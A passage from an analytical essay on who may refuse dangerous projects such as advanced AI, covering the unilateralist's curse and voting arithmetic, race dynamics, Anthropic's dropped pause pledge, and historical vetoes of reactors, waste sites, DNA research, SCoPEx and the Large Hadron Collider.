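The *Foreign Affairs* essay questions whether the nuclear treaty worked, which people who want a similar treaty for AI tend to assume. It points out that South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under American pressure, and that Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs because of the cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to get the bomb, and did. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships, so luck also played a part in the long peace among nuclear powers.

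This is a good argument against promising that a treaty would make AI safe, but it does little to show that a treaty isn't worth trying, since there are nine nuclear powers, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy had feared by the 1970s. According to the essay, AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action, and waiting for one would be too dangerous.

AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. This makes it harder to win votes for strict rules, though that political difficulty isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is. It also means that the evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe is weaker than the evidence for nuclear weapons was after 1945, and sceptics can fairly say so. The break-in at Hugging Face adds only a little to that evidence.

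Other critics doubt that rivals would keep an agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, says that treating AI as a class of weapons suitable for arms control is a category error, and expects China to break any rules it accepts. It compares this with Soviet behaviour under nuclear treaties, so it relies on nuclear history although it rejects the nuclear comparison. If the institute is right, an agreement would need better inspection or might not be worth signing, but AI built without an agreement would be no safer for outsiders.

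In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth draws a lesson about races from the Cold War, not a rule about ownership. He compares the AI race to Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and if neither does, both may die. The strategist Thomas Schelling used such games to explain how two careful governments could still end up in a nuclear war that neither wanted. A crash could also kill the nurse, who is in neither car.

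LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing an international system. Licensing is the part of nuclear policy that best fits domestic governance, because it lets the public refuse a particular model while keeping the benefits of AI. Limits on chips could support licensing while chips stay scarce. A ban on private ownership would need stronger evidence that AI had reached the stage Amodei described, and someone other than Amodei would have to judge when it had.

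The licence would also have to cover testing before release. Amodei's own comparison with aircraft supports this, because American rules require test flights to take place over open water or thinly populated land, long before the aircraft carries paying passengers. A similar rule for AI would set conditions on how developers test a model and what it can reach if it gets out.

An American licence would still leave the nurse relying on American officials. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing from space law, which makes a country responsible for what its private companies do in orbit. Under such a rule, Kenya could hold the United States responsible for damage caused by a Californian AI company. In a 1978 precedent, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. The Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars, but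 Canada had been given no chance to refuse the launch.

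## Whether a veto prevents mistakes or only causes different ones

If Canada could have vetoed the launch of the Soviet satellite, its north would have stayed free of radioactive debris. But if every country under a satellite's path could veto its launch, the world might have no weather satellites. Whether vetoes more often stop disasters or useful projects depends partly on how many people can refuse and how many of them have to agree.

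### Five people who mean well

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England for hunting and "a touch of home". Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues use Austin to illustrate the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a bad project to go ahead when any one of many well-meaning people can start it.

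Their explanation holds even if nobody is greedy or stupid. Suppose nobody knows a project's true value, which is positive if the project does more good than harm. Each person's estimate equals the true value plus an independent random error, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. Anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead.

Take a project whose true value is −1, and let the errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. A person wrongly goes ahead only if their error is greater than +1, which happens 15.9 percent of the time. A single decision-maker is therefore right 84.1 percent of the time. If any of five people can start the project, it stays on the shelf only when all five are right:

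- chance that all five are right: 0.841⁵ = 0.42
- chance that at least one is wrong: 1 − 0.42 = 0.58

In general, the chance that at least one of *N* people wrongly starts a project of negative value *V* is 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ, where *F*(*x*) is the chance that a person's error is below *x*. Each of the five people is as sensible as the single decision-maker, but the project goes ahead more often because the most optimistic of them decides, much as the bidder who most overestimated the prize tends to win an auction.

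Now suppose the project is worth +1 and any of the five can block it. Each person wrongly thinks it harmful if their error is below −1, which again happens 15.9 percent of the time. The project survives only if all five are right, so at least one of them blocks it 58 percent of the time. Someone who can block a project alone is called a spoiler. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so Baldr has to stay in the underworld.

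A majority vote does much better in both cases. The bad project goes ahead only if at least three of the five people make the same mistake:

- exactly three wrong: 10 × 0.159³ × 0.841² = 0.028
- exactly four wrong: 5 × 0.159⁴ × 0.841 = 0.003
- all five wrong: 0.159⁵ = 0.0001

The total is about 3 percent. By the same arithmetic, a majority blocks the good project about 3 percent of the time. Other voting rules make one error less likely and the other more likely.

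| How many of the five must say yes? | Chance that they approve a project worth −1 | Chance that they block a project worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58% | 0.01% |
| Two | 18% | 0.3% |
| Three | 3% | 3% |
| Four | 0.3% | 18% |
| Five | 0.01% | 58% |

Requiring unanimity becomes unworkable as the group grows. A project worth +3 is so good that only about one person in 740 would misjudge it, but if 1,000 people each had a veto, at least one of them would block it 74 percent of the time.

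### What the model leaves out

Everyone in the model wants only what is best for the world. In reality, a company that keeps the profits and shares the danger might go ahead even if it knew the true value was −1, and a vote among five such companies would not help. Spoilers have private motives too. Bostrom and colleagues note that vetoes in the UN Security Council partly reflect national interests, although governments usually defend them as good for the world.

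The model also assumes that people make their mistakes independently. If all five instead rely on the same flawed safety test and share exactly the same error, they will all be wrong together 16 percent of the time, so the chance of a mistake is 16 percent under every rule in the table. Adding voters helps only if they bring different evidence or different ways of thinking.

The model also assumes that the project has the same value for everybody, a simplification that matters more for outsiders. A chemical plant might be worth +1 to the world as a whole and −5 to the family next door. The family would be right to refuse it, but their refusal counts as an error in the model. The arithmetic is therefore no answer to the moral claim that nobody may risk the nurse's life without her agreement. It only predicts how often a rule will produce good results for people in general.

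Finally, the curse mainly affects close calls. If the project in the example were worth −3 instead of −1, the chance that any of the five people would start it would be under 1 percent. Projects that could cause a catastrophe are often close calls in this sense. Their value depends heavily on a small probability that nobody can measure, so errors in estimating the value are large compared with the value itself.

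### When a wrongful yes is worse than a wrongful no

The table treats the two mistakes as equally bad, but voters can repeal a mistaken ban and cannot undo a catastrophe.

This favours requiring more than a majority, but only up to a point. Requiring four votes instead of three prevents about three wrongful approvals for every 100 bad projects and causes about 15 more wrongful refusals for every 100 good ones. If good and bad projects are equally common, the stricter rule is worthwhile when a wrongful approval does more than about five times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Moving from four votes to five is worthwhile only when a wrongful approval does about 150 times as much harm. That might well be true of a project that could kill everyone, but it would not be true of a noisy factory.

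The two thresholds also depend on the quality of the proposals. If only one project in ten is bad, they rise ninefold, to about 48 and 1,300. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) found more generally that majority rule is best when committee members are equally likely to err in either direction and the expected losses from bad projects equal the expected gains from good ones. Committees should require wider agreement if the expected losses are larger than the gains and members are more likely to approve bad projects than to reject good ones.

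A large group has a better option than unanimity. Suppose 100 people judge independently, with the same errors as before, and a project needs 75 votes. They would block a project worth +1 less than 1 percent of the time and would practically never approve one worth −1. This result depends heavily on independence, since 100 people who all trust the same expert judge no better than that expert.

Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, reached a three-quarters rule through a different argument, which doesn't assume that anyone is mistaken. Countries want different amounts of climate engineering, and it is so cheap that the country wanting the most could impose its choice on everyone. Suppose each unit too much hurts a person three times as badly as each unit too little. If 80 people out of 100 want one more unit, they gain 80 in total and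 the other 20 lose 60, so the increase is worthwhile. If only 70 want it, the gain is 70 and the loss is 90. The gain and loss are equal when 75 people want it.

Weitzman proposed a world assembly with votes in proportion to population. An increase in climate engineering would need three-quarters of the votes, and a quarter would be enough to force a decrease. He chose the ratio of three to one somewhat arbitrarily and admitted that the plan was naive. It would give outsiders a veto, but using it would take a large minority, so a single holdout could not block a project. Kenya has less than 1 percent of the world's people, so the nurse's government would need allies. The ratio also looks far too low for a danger that could kill people.

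### Remedies, and the record of people who acted alone

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who want to act for the common good become less willing to start or block a project alone. They suggest three ways of following it.

People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may resolve the disagreement, but it takes time, and sometimes people are afraid to release that very information.

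People can also correct for their own position in the group. Someone about to act alone should ask what the project is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it. In one version of the model, if two people can each act alone, each should wait until they estimate the project's value to be at least 0.54. With four people, the threshold is 1. Someone about to block a project should make the opposite correction and consider whether she is just the most pessimistic person in the group.

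The remaining way is to keep one's opinion but leave the decision to a law, a vote or even an imagined vote. An arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would also remove the bias, but nobody would accept it. If only people able to start the project can vote, the electorate leaves out those who thought it was a bad idea and so never learned how, along with everyone else the project could hurt. Bostrom and colleagues present arguments for and against limiting the vote in this way and don't settle the question, but a vote among AI companies would clearly not protect the nurse.

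They also concede that history may not support their principle, since much of what people now call progress was achieved by mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought they should stay secret, so he would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result.

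An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, builds on this concession by adding the examples of Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery; and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ideas already hold people back, so another reason to conform would slow progress.

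These examples are a good defence of dissent, but they do little to justify dangerous projects. Schindler and Tubman defied people who did not care about the common good, so the model does not apply to them. None of the three put millions of strangers at risk. The essay also lists Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. He helped prevent a catastrophe by refusing to go along with a system, so his case supports the veto more than it supports building something dangerous alone.

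Bostrom and colleagues offer two other replies. People may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. People in the past may also have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. That would no longer be true of scientists who win prizes for being first.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that acting on one's own judgement is safe when later checks can catch mistakes. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. The unilateralist's curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, where later stages may not catch a mistake. He thought future AI belonged in all three categories.

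### The price of getting everyone to agree

A veto can block a project even when everybody knows it is a good one. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained why in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book on voting rules. They asked how many members of a group a sensible person would require to agree before the group could act.

Such a person has to weigh the harm that other people's decisions may do her against the time and effort of reaching agreement. Requiring more people to agree reduces the harm, which reaches zero under unanimity because she can refuse anything that hurts her. It also increases the time and effort, which rise very steeply near unanimity. She should choose the rule that minimizes the sum of the two.

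The steep rise comes from holding out, as the landowners did when the town wanted their plots for a park. Suppose a plant would leave $80 million to share after its builder had fully compensated ten neighbours for the damage. If all ten have a veto and two insist on $50 million each, the deal collapses. If eight signatures are enough, the builder can do without the two greediest neighbours, so neighbours have little reason to hold out. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter, Buchanan and Tullock describe towns where any 20 percent of nearby owners could block an exception to the zoning rules. Getting 80 percent to agree was much easier than getting everyone to agree.

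The two neighbours who do not sign may end up with the damage and no payment. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) argues, as Hansson does, that such a rule is not consent, but it accepts that a community may choose one to avoid paralysis. Giving more votes to people with more at stake might improve the rule. The paper warns that people would then exaggerate their stakes, so somebody would have to measure their actual exposure.

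Wide agreement also takes time. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2024) models a legislature that must approve a railway before anyone knows which districts it will serve. Because approval needs broad support, the members sometimes wait longer for information than is best for them as a group, but they never decide too early. Delaying a railway means a few more years of bad roads, but people could die if a vaccine were held up in the same way.

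Buchanan and Tullock think that someone who could be severely harmed by a decision may reasonably insist on something close to unanimity and accept the time and effort of bargaining. They were thinking mainly of owners who feared that the government would take their property. Their argument doesn't clearly extend to a strong veto over catastrophic hazards, because unanimity protects whoever is content with what happens when people fail to agree. That is the nurse if a project needs everyone's permission, but the company if a ban needs it.

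They also recommend making decisions in the smallest group that includes everyone affected, because large and divided groups find it hardest to agree. For a hazard that could kill anyone on Earth, that group is all of humanity.

### If one builder stops and another goes ahead

Companies often object that stopping them would achieve nothing because a less careful rival would take over. Anthropic used this argument in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if its models became too capable for its safety measures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's warning in the new policy that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also argued there that responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research.

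A company has an obvious interest in believing this, but it could still be true. Suppose a careful company's project has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and a careless rival's has a 3 percent chance.

- If only one of them will ever finish, and the rival is certain to replace the careful company, a veto over the careful company raises the risk from 1 percent to 3 percent. The veto helps only if the rival has less than one chance in three of going ahead.
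- If both will finish whatever happens, their combined risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.97, or about 4 percent. Stopping the careful company cuts it to 3 percent.
- If both will finish, but the careful company's research would halve the rival's risk, their combined risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.985, or about 2.5 percent. Stopping the careful company raises it to 3 percent.

The objection therefore succeeds only if the careful company would keep the rival from building or make the rival's project much safer. Even then, it shows only that a veto would do harm, not that the company has a right to proceed.

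Stopping one builder may also change what the others do. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine the claim that a country should hurry to build AI as capable as people before its rivals do. They begin with illustrative scores that fit the claim, since each of two countries scores higher by racing, whatever the other does. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

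Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the scores. They think a race is more dangerous than its supporters admit, so they lower the score for mutual racing to 1. They doubt that the winner would dominate the world, since rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres, so they give a lone racer 3. Cooperation would reduce the dangers further, so they raise mutual restraint to 5. The exact scores mean little, but their order now implies that a country does best by holding back if its rival does, and gains from racing only if its rival races.

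They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider that case unrealistic, because a country that holds back gives its rival less to fear and leaves time for an agreement. This reasoning is more convincing for two governments watching each other than for a company in a crowded market, which may lose customers to competitors if it pauses.

Fear of disaster may not slow competitors down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals developing a technology that could destroy them all. It finds conditions in which they rush to deploy it even though they expect the result to be worse than nothing. A higher risk of catastrophe makes such conditions more common. A company that waits gives up the prize but is still destroyed if its rival causes the disaster.

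A rule that covers every builder avoids much of this problem. Take the original scores, under which racing is always the better choice, and add a penalty of 3 for anyone who races. Racing now yields 1 if the rival holds back and −1 if the rival races, while holding back yields 3 and 0 in the same two cases, so each side does better by holding back whatever the other does. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. That is a reason to adopt a general rule rather than none.

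The penalty works only if somebody can detect racing and is willing to punish it. Relying on the builders' own reports would be unwise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's argument that its old pledge gave it a reason not to declare a model dangerous, because that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Outside inspectors would not have that motive.

A law in one country also doesn't bind builders in other countries. Bostrom and colleagues point out that national laws can move the curse from companies to governments, because the most optimistic government is the most likely to allow a project. If 20 governments independently judged a project whose true value was −1, with the errors used above, the chance that at least one would allow it is 1 − 0.841²⁰, or about 97 percent. A treaty could prevent this, but if it needed every capable country's signature, any one of them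 could block it or demand payment for signing.

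## What happened when outsiders could say no

In the voting models, a refusal ends the matter, but real refusals have been messier. Voters, town councils, an American state and an indigenous people's council have all tried to stop projects they thought dangerous. One lost in Congress but got its way nine years later.

### Two popular votes on reactors

By the summer of 1978, Austria had a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube about 35 kilometres from Vienna. It had all its permits, according to *The unique features about the Austrian people's No to Zwentendorf NPP*, by the anti-nuclear group PLAGE. Its owners were electricity companies that belonged mostly to the state and the provinces, so it was not a private project. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, let voters decide whether to switch it on. On 5 November they voted against it by 50.47 percent to 49.53, a margin of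 30,068 votes.

Nuclear Monitor's *The unique features about Austria 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power* (1998) notes that the result was binding. In December parliament banned nuclear power altogether, and the ban is still law. *After the referendum*, on the plant's website, puts the total cost at 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion, including maintenance and winding up the company. PLAGE recalls that the strongest argument for a yes vote was that Austria couldn't waste so much money. This was partly a mistake, because the money was gone whichever way people voted, but voters did give up the electricity that a finished plant could have produced.

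The vote may have been partly about Kreisky as well as the reactor. He had linked his own future to a yes, so people who wanted him out had a reason to vote no, though he stayed in office after the vote. Pelinka's *The nuclear power referendum in Austria* (1983) describes the campaign as an indirect confrontation between government and opposition. PLAGE's *„Kreisky-Effekt“ zugunsten des Nein* disputes that Kreisky's stake in the result helped the reactor's opponents, but the margin was so small that almost anything could have decided it.

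In August 1996, Maki, a Japanese coastal town of 30,000 people, voted on a nuclear reactor that Tohoku Electric, a private power company, had wanted to build there for decades. The company first bought land by pretending it would build a health resort, according to *Abandoned plans for Suzu and Maki Nuclear Power Plants*, an account by CNIC, another anti-nuclear group. Turnout was 88 percent, and 61 percent of voters rejected the reactor.

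The Japanese town's vote against a nuclear plant had no legal force. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In Historic Vote, Japanese Town Rejects Nuclear Plant*, supporters of nuclear power dominated the town council, and the referendum went ahead because one of them voted for it by mistake. After the result, officials and power companies promised to work harder at persuading people.

The reactor's opponents stopped it with property rights, which usually help builders ignore their neighbours. The mayor refused to sell the company a town-owned plot next to the planned site of the reactor's core. In 1999 he sold it to opponents of the plant without the council's approval. Supporters of the plant sued, but the courts upheld the sale, and the company gave up in December 2003.

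Tohoku Electric may have had other reasons to stop. Another private plan, for a plant at Suzu, collapsed in the same month, and CNIC quotes the president of one of the companies behind it, who blamed weak demand and fiercer price competition as well as local resistance. If demand had been strong, Tohoku Electric might have tried harder to find a way around the missing plot.

### Towns that agreed to take nuclear waste

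Finland gives municipalities a much clearer power to refuse. A company that wants to build a major nuclear facility must persuade the government that the project is in the overall interest of society, and the government cannot approve it if the host municipality objects. In 1999 Posiva applied to bury used reactor fuel at Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki. The Finnish Government's *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000* (2001) names the two power producers that set up Posiva. The state was the majority owner of one of them, Fortum, so the project was only partly private.

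Eurajoki's council approved Posiva's nuclear waste site by 20 votes to 7 in January 2000. The government agreed that December, and parliament ratified the decision in May 2001 by 159 votes to 3, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Finland approves world's first waste site* reported. The decision still stands, and Posiva has since dug the tunnels.

Posiva had investigated four sites and found them all suitable. Posiva's *Selecting the Site* explains that local consent was highest in Eurajoki and Loviisa, and that Eurajoki had more room and already held most of the fuel. Both places had reactors. Jalonen (2014) adds that people in Eurajoki were used to nuclear plants, had benefited from them and expected the repository to bring jobs.

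The veto also gave the council something to bargain with. A working party of town and company representatives met 21 times in the two years before the vote, and the town got help paying for a new home for elderly people. Researchers could read the minutes only after a court ruling in 2006. The veto belonged to the councillors, and residents had no easy way to find out what the town was getting in exchange for it.

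Sweden's Environmental Code contains a similar veto. The government can override it for nuclear waste if the need is great enough and no better site is available, but has never had to. In the 1990s, voters in two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, rejected even a closer study of their land. SKB, the nuclear industry's waste company, went elsewhere and eventually chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, which already had three reactors. Like Posiva, SKB is owned by both private and state-owned power companies.

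In 2020, 82 percent of poll respondents in Östhammar supported the repository, according to *Swedish community votes 'yes' for a Geological Disposal Facility* (2020). That October the council approved it by 38 votes to 7. *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel*, a report by the environmental group MKG, says some councillors asked why they couldn't first wait for the results of an experiment on the planned storage method. The government granted a licence in January 2022.

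SKB's owners had promised local investment worth up to two billion kronor. About three-quarters of it was for Oskarshamn, the finalist that did not get the repository, so neither town had to take the waste to get most of the money. Oskarshamn had a veto over the plant that would seal the fuel into canisters and approved it in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *Swedish government gives go-ahead for used fuel repository*.

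### A state and a county that refused

In 1987 the US Congress told the Department of Energy to stop comparing sites for the country's nuclear waste and study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power stations. The repository was a government project. The law let Nevada object, but a simple majority in each house of Congress could override the objection. The governor objected in April 2002, and Congress had overridden him by July.

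Nevada kept fighting the project with lawsuits and votes. In 2007 one of its senators, Harry Reid, became majority leader, which gave him great influence over Senate spending. Barack Obama promised during the 2008 campaign to abandon the project, and Congress ended its funding in 2011, although the law still named Yucca Mountain as the site. By 2008 the country had spent about $9 billion on it. By 2015 the government had also paid power companies $5.3 billion in compensation, because it had agreed to take their waste from 1998 and had nowhere to put it.

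A private company finished the Shoreham reactor on Long Island, New York, in the mid-1980s. Suffolk County had no legal power to reject a reactor as unsafe, because federal law leaves that judgement to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the commission required evacuation plans and expected local officials to help carry them out. In 1983 the county decided that no plan could work and refused to take part in one. Long Island is narrow, and many people living east of the plant would have had to drive towards it to escape.

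The governor supported the county. Federal regulators eventually changed their rules to let them accept a company's own plan, and in 1989 they granted a full licence. By then the company had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar, in return for higher electricity rates. Shoreham had cost about $6 billion and never sold any power. The company's customers paid most of that cost, so many of the people the refusal protected also paid for it. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people who gain safety from a ban would similarly have to help pay for it, although Long Islanders had little choice about paying.

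### A pause at Harvard and a balloon that never flew

In 1976 Harvard, a private university, planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. Some biologists feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), held crowded public hearings. It then called for a three-month pause in the riskier experiments and later extended the pause. Both universities complied.

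Cambridge appointed a panel of residents who did not work in the field. They spent months questioning scientists on both sides and recommended letting the research go ahead under somewhat stricter rules than the federal ones. In February 1977 the council agreed. Its rules applied to everyone in the city, including private companies, while the federal guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money. The delay had lasted about seven months. The city still regulates this research, and it became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology, so the rules evidently did not keep companies away.

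Harvard researchers planned a balloon experiment, SCoPEx, funded by private donations, to study how reflective particles behave in the upper atmosphere. They intended to test the balloon's equipment over northern Sweden in June 2021 without releasing any particles. A later flight might have released up to two kilograms of chalk dust. The Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people of northern Europe, joined Swedish environmental groups in asking for a halt. They complained that nobody had consulted them and that the research could lead towards a technology that posed risks to the whole world.

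None of the objectors had a legal veto. But Harvard had set up an advisory committee, which recommended waiting until the researchers had consulted people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024. The objection was mainly about where the research might lead, as the balloon itself posed almost no danger. Harvard was vulnerable to this objection because it cared about its reputation. Soon afterwards, private firms began releasing sulphur without consulting anyone, and they were harder to embarrass.

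### Asking a judge to save the world

People who have no vote and no land can still go to court, and several did so to try to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a machine under the French-Swiss border that smashes particles together. They feared that it might create a small black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth. Its builder, CERN, is an organisation of European governments, so this was not a private project either. Most physicists answered that cosmic rays had always caused such collisions in the atmosphere without harm.

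The first difficulty was finding a court that could give orders to CERN. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) recounts that a Swiss court dismissed one suit because a treaty gives CERN immunity. The European Court of Human Rights refused an urgent request in a brief email that gave no reasons.

Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued, arguing that the American government should have studied the environmental effects of CERN's collider before helping to build it. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii found that the law they relied on covered only "major" federal actions, and that the American role was not one. The United States had paid $531 million of an estimated $5.84 billion, about 9 percent, and had no vote on CERN's council. Gillmor accepted that the debate concerned more people than physicists, but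 thought it belonged in the political process. American politics could not have settled it either, because Congress had no control over CERN.

Wagner appealed and lost for a different reason. In the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three judges held that he lacked standing, meaning the right to bring the case. In an American federal court, a plaintiff has to show:

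- an actual injury or a credible threat of one;
- a connection between the injury and what the defendant did;
- a likelihood that winning the case would put things right.

Wagner failed all three tests. The judges called his fear speculative. The American government did not run the collider, so its failure to produce a study could not cause the Earth's destruction. Wagner had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so a ruling in his favour would not have stopped the collider.

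Standing keeps courts from ruling on every policy that somebody dislikes, but it works badly for worldwide hazards. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), in a brief for physicists including two Nobel prizewinners, argued that the plaintiffs had no "particularized injury". On a strict reading, villagers could sue over a machine that might kill only their village, but nobody could sue over one that might kill everyone. The appeal judges did not base their decision on the Foundation's argument.

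A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, wanted her government to use its vote on CERN's council to limit the collider's energy. Germany's constitutional court accepted that the state has a duty to protect life, and that the worse a possible harm is, the lower the probability needed to trigger this duty (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010). Under this standard, science must be able to rule out an apocalyptic harm for practical purposes.

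She still lost, because a complainant must explain coherently how a feared disaster could happen, however large it would be. She had to address the physicists' counterarguments, not just point out that nobody had disproved her theory by experiment, and by her own account nobody had published or even outlined some of the ideas she relied on. Without this requirement, the court reasoned, anyone could stop any research by inventing a warning to fit it. The court contrasted her case with earlier ones about nuclear power, in which everybody agreed that the radioactivity was deadly and disputed only whether engineers could contain it.

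This is a sensible way to separate serious warnings from idle ones, but it puts a heavy burden on outsiders, who often know less than the builder. The nurse in Nairobi would struggle to explain on her own how a Californian project might kill her. Her best evidence would be that the company itself believes its project is dangerous, which CERN never believed about its own. A Californian court could also stop the company. But she would still have to convince a judge that a small chance of dying counts as an injury.

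### Why judges struggle with tiny chances

Judges are used to deciding whether someone has a right to stop a harm that is plainly happening, such as the cement dust in *Boomer*. Johnson observes that in a case about pure risk, the harm itself is uncertain, and may remain so for ever if the judge stops the project.

The usual test for an emergency order makes this worse. Under one version, a plaintiff must raise "serious questions" and show that refusing the order would hurt them much more than granting it would hurt the other side. The end of the world outweighs any delay to an experiment, so the decision depends on whether the questions are serious. The judge cannot check the physics, and the hearing may come ten days after the plaintiff gives notice. The experts who could explain the physics either have careers that depend on the field or believe the experiment is about to kill them.

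Arithmetic doesn't rescue the judge. If the loss of humanity counts as infinite, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it also has an infinite expected cost, and the judge must forbid everything. A finite figure avoids this but gives unstable answers. Johnson goes through a calculation by Richard Posner, an American judge, for an older collider on Long Island:

- benefits over ten years: $2.1 billion
- construction and operation: $1.7 billion
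- expected cost of extinction: one in a million × $500 trillion = $0.5 billion
- net result: a loss of $0.1 billion

Posner admitted that his figure of $250 million for the annual benefit was an arbitrary guess. Johnson tries $350 million instead, and values a life at $35,000 rather than Posner's $50,000. With those figures, the same collider produces a gain of about $1.1 billion. Nobody could say which guesses were better, so a judge cannot use the calculation to decide what to do.

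Courts have sometimes acted to prevent a disaster that was unlikely. In a 1946 Kentucky case that Johnson describes, a railway wanted to stop a coal company from removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside above its track. The trial judge refused because a landslide would kill people only if it hit a passing train. The appeal court reversed the decision, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Everyone already knew that mountains can slide and that a slide can crush a train, so the judges did not need any new physics. The German court made much the same distinction between a known danger with uncertain odds and a danger that might not exist.

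Johnson suggests that judges who cannot follow the science should examine the people doing it. They could ask whether the theory has been changing, whether the work has contained mistakes, and whether the reviewers' money or careers depend on the answer. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators blamed NASA's culture as much as the piece of foam that had damaged the craft. In the Hawaii case, the safety report that American officials relied on came from CERN's own assessment group, which a judge can take into account without understanding the physics. The method can mislead, because the care people take doesn't always show whether what they build is dangerous, but it would at least give outsiders a hearing.

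The collider has been running since 2009, and the Earth is still here.

### What the refusals led to

| Project | Private? | Who could refuse, and how | Decision | Cost or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwentendorf reactor | No | All Austrian voters, in a binding referendum | Refused in 1978, and the ban remains | About €1 billion |
| Maki reactor | Yes | The town, by keeping its land | Refused, and the company gave up in 2003 | Decades of planning |
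| Olkiluoto waste site | Partly | The municipal council, by law | Agreed in 2000 | Two years of bargaining |
| Forsmark waste site | Partly | The municipal council, by law | Agreed in 2020 | Decades of searching, plus local investment |
| Yucca Mountain waste site | No | Nevada, until Congress overrode it | Refused in 2002, overridden, and then unfunded from 2011 | At least $9 billion |
| Shoreham reactor | Yes | Suffolk County, by not helping to plan an evacuation | Refused in 1983, and the plant never sold power | About $6 billion |
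| DNA research in Cambridge | Yes | The city council | Paused in 1976, then allowed under rules that remain | About seven months |
| SCoPEx balloon | Yes | Nobody by law, but critics could embarrass Harvard | Halted in 2021 and ended in 2024 | The whole experiment |
| Large Hadron Collider | No | Nobody outside CERN's member states | Went ahead | Almost none |

These cases are not a random sample. Most of them became famous because somebody fought the project, and nobody keeps a list of projects that builders dropped because they expected a refusal. The hazards were also either fairly local, as with a reactor, or very unlikely, as with the collider. None of the cases in the table involved a project with a serious chance of killing people all over the world.

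The waste sites offer some evidence that a firm veto makes agreement easier. Finnish and Swedish towns could talk to the company without fear of losing control, and SKB's withdrawal from Storuman and Malå showed that a refusal would count. Nevada knew from the start that Congress could overrule it, so it had little reason to discuss terms. But the Nordic towns that agreed, unlike Nevada, already lived with reactors, which may explain much of the difference. A veto also doesn't guarantee agreement. In 2013 Cumbria County Council in north-west England ended a search for a waste site there, although the two district councils involved wanted to continue.

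The people closest to the danger were not always the most opposed. In 1978 a narrow majority in Lower Austria, where the Zwentendorf reactor stands, voted to start it, as did 55 percent of voters in nearby Vienna. In Vorarlberg, at the far western end of the country, 84 percent voted against it. People near a plant may know more about it, or they may just want the jobs. The Los Angeles Times reported that a fisherman in northern Japan who worried about a planned reactor said he couldn't wholly reject it if it helped the local economy. Income per person in the nearby village of Rokkasho had risen from $18,700 to $28,000 after it accepted nuclear facilities.

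Cambridge did best at separating the danger from the fears around it, because its panel had time to question the experts and could attach conditions. Suffolk County's objection also concerned a real danger, but the county could express it only by refusing to plan.

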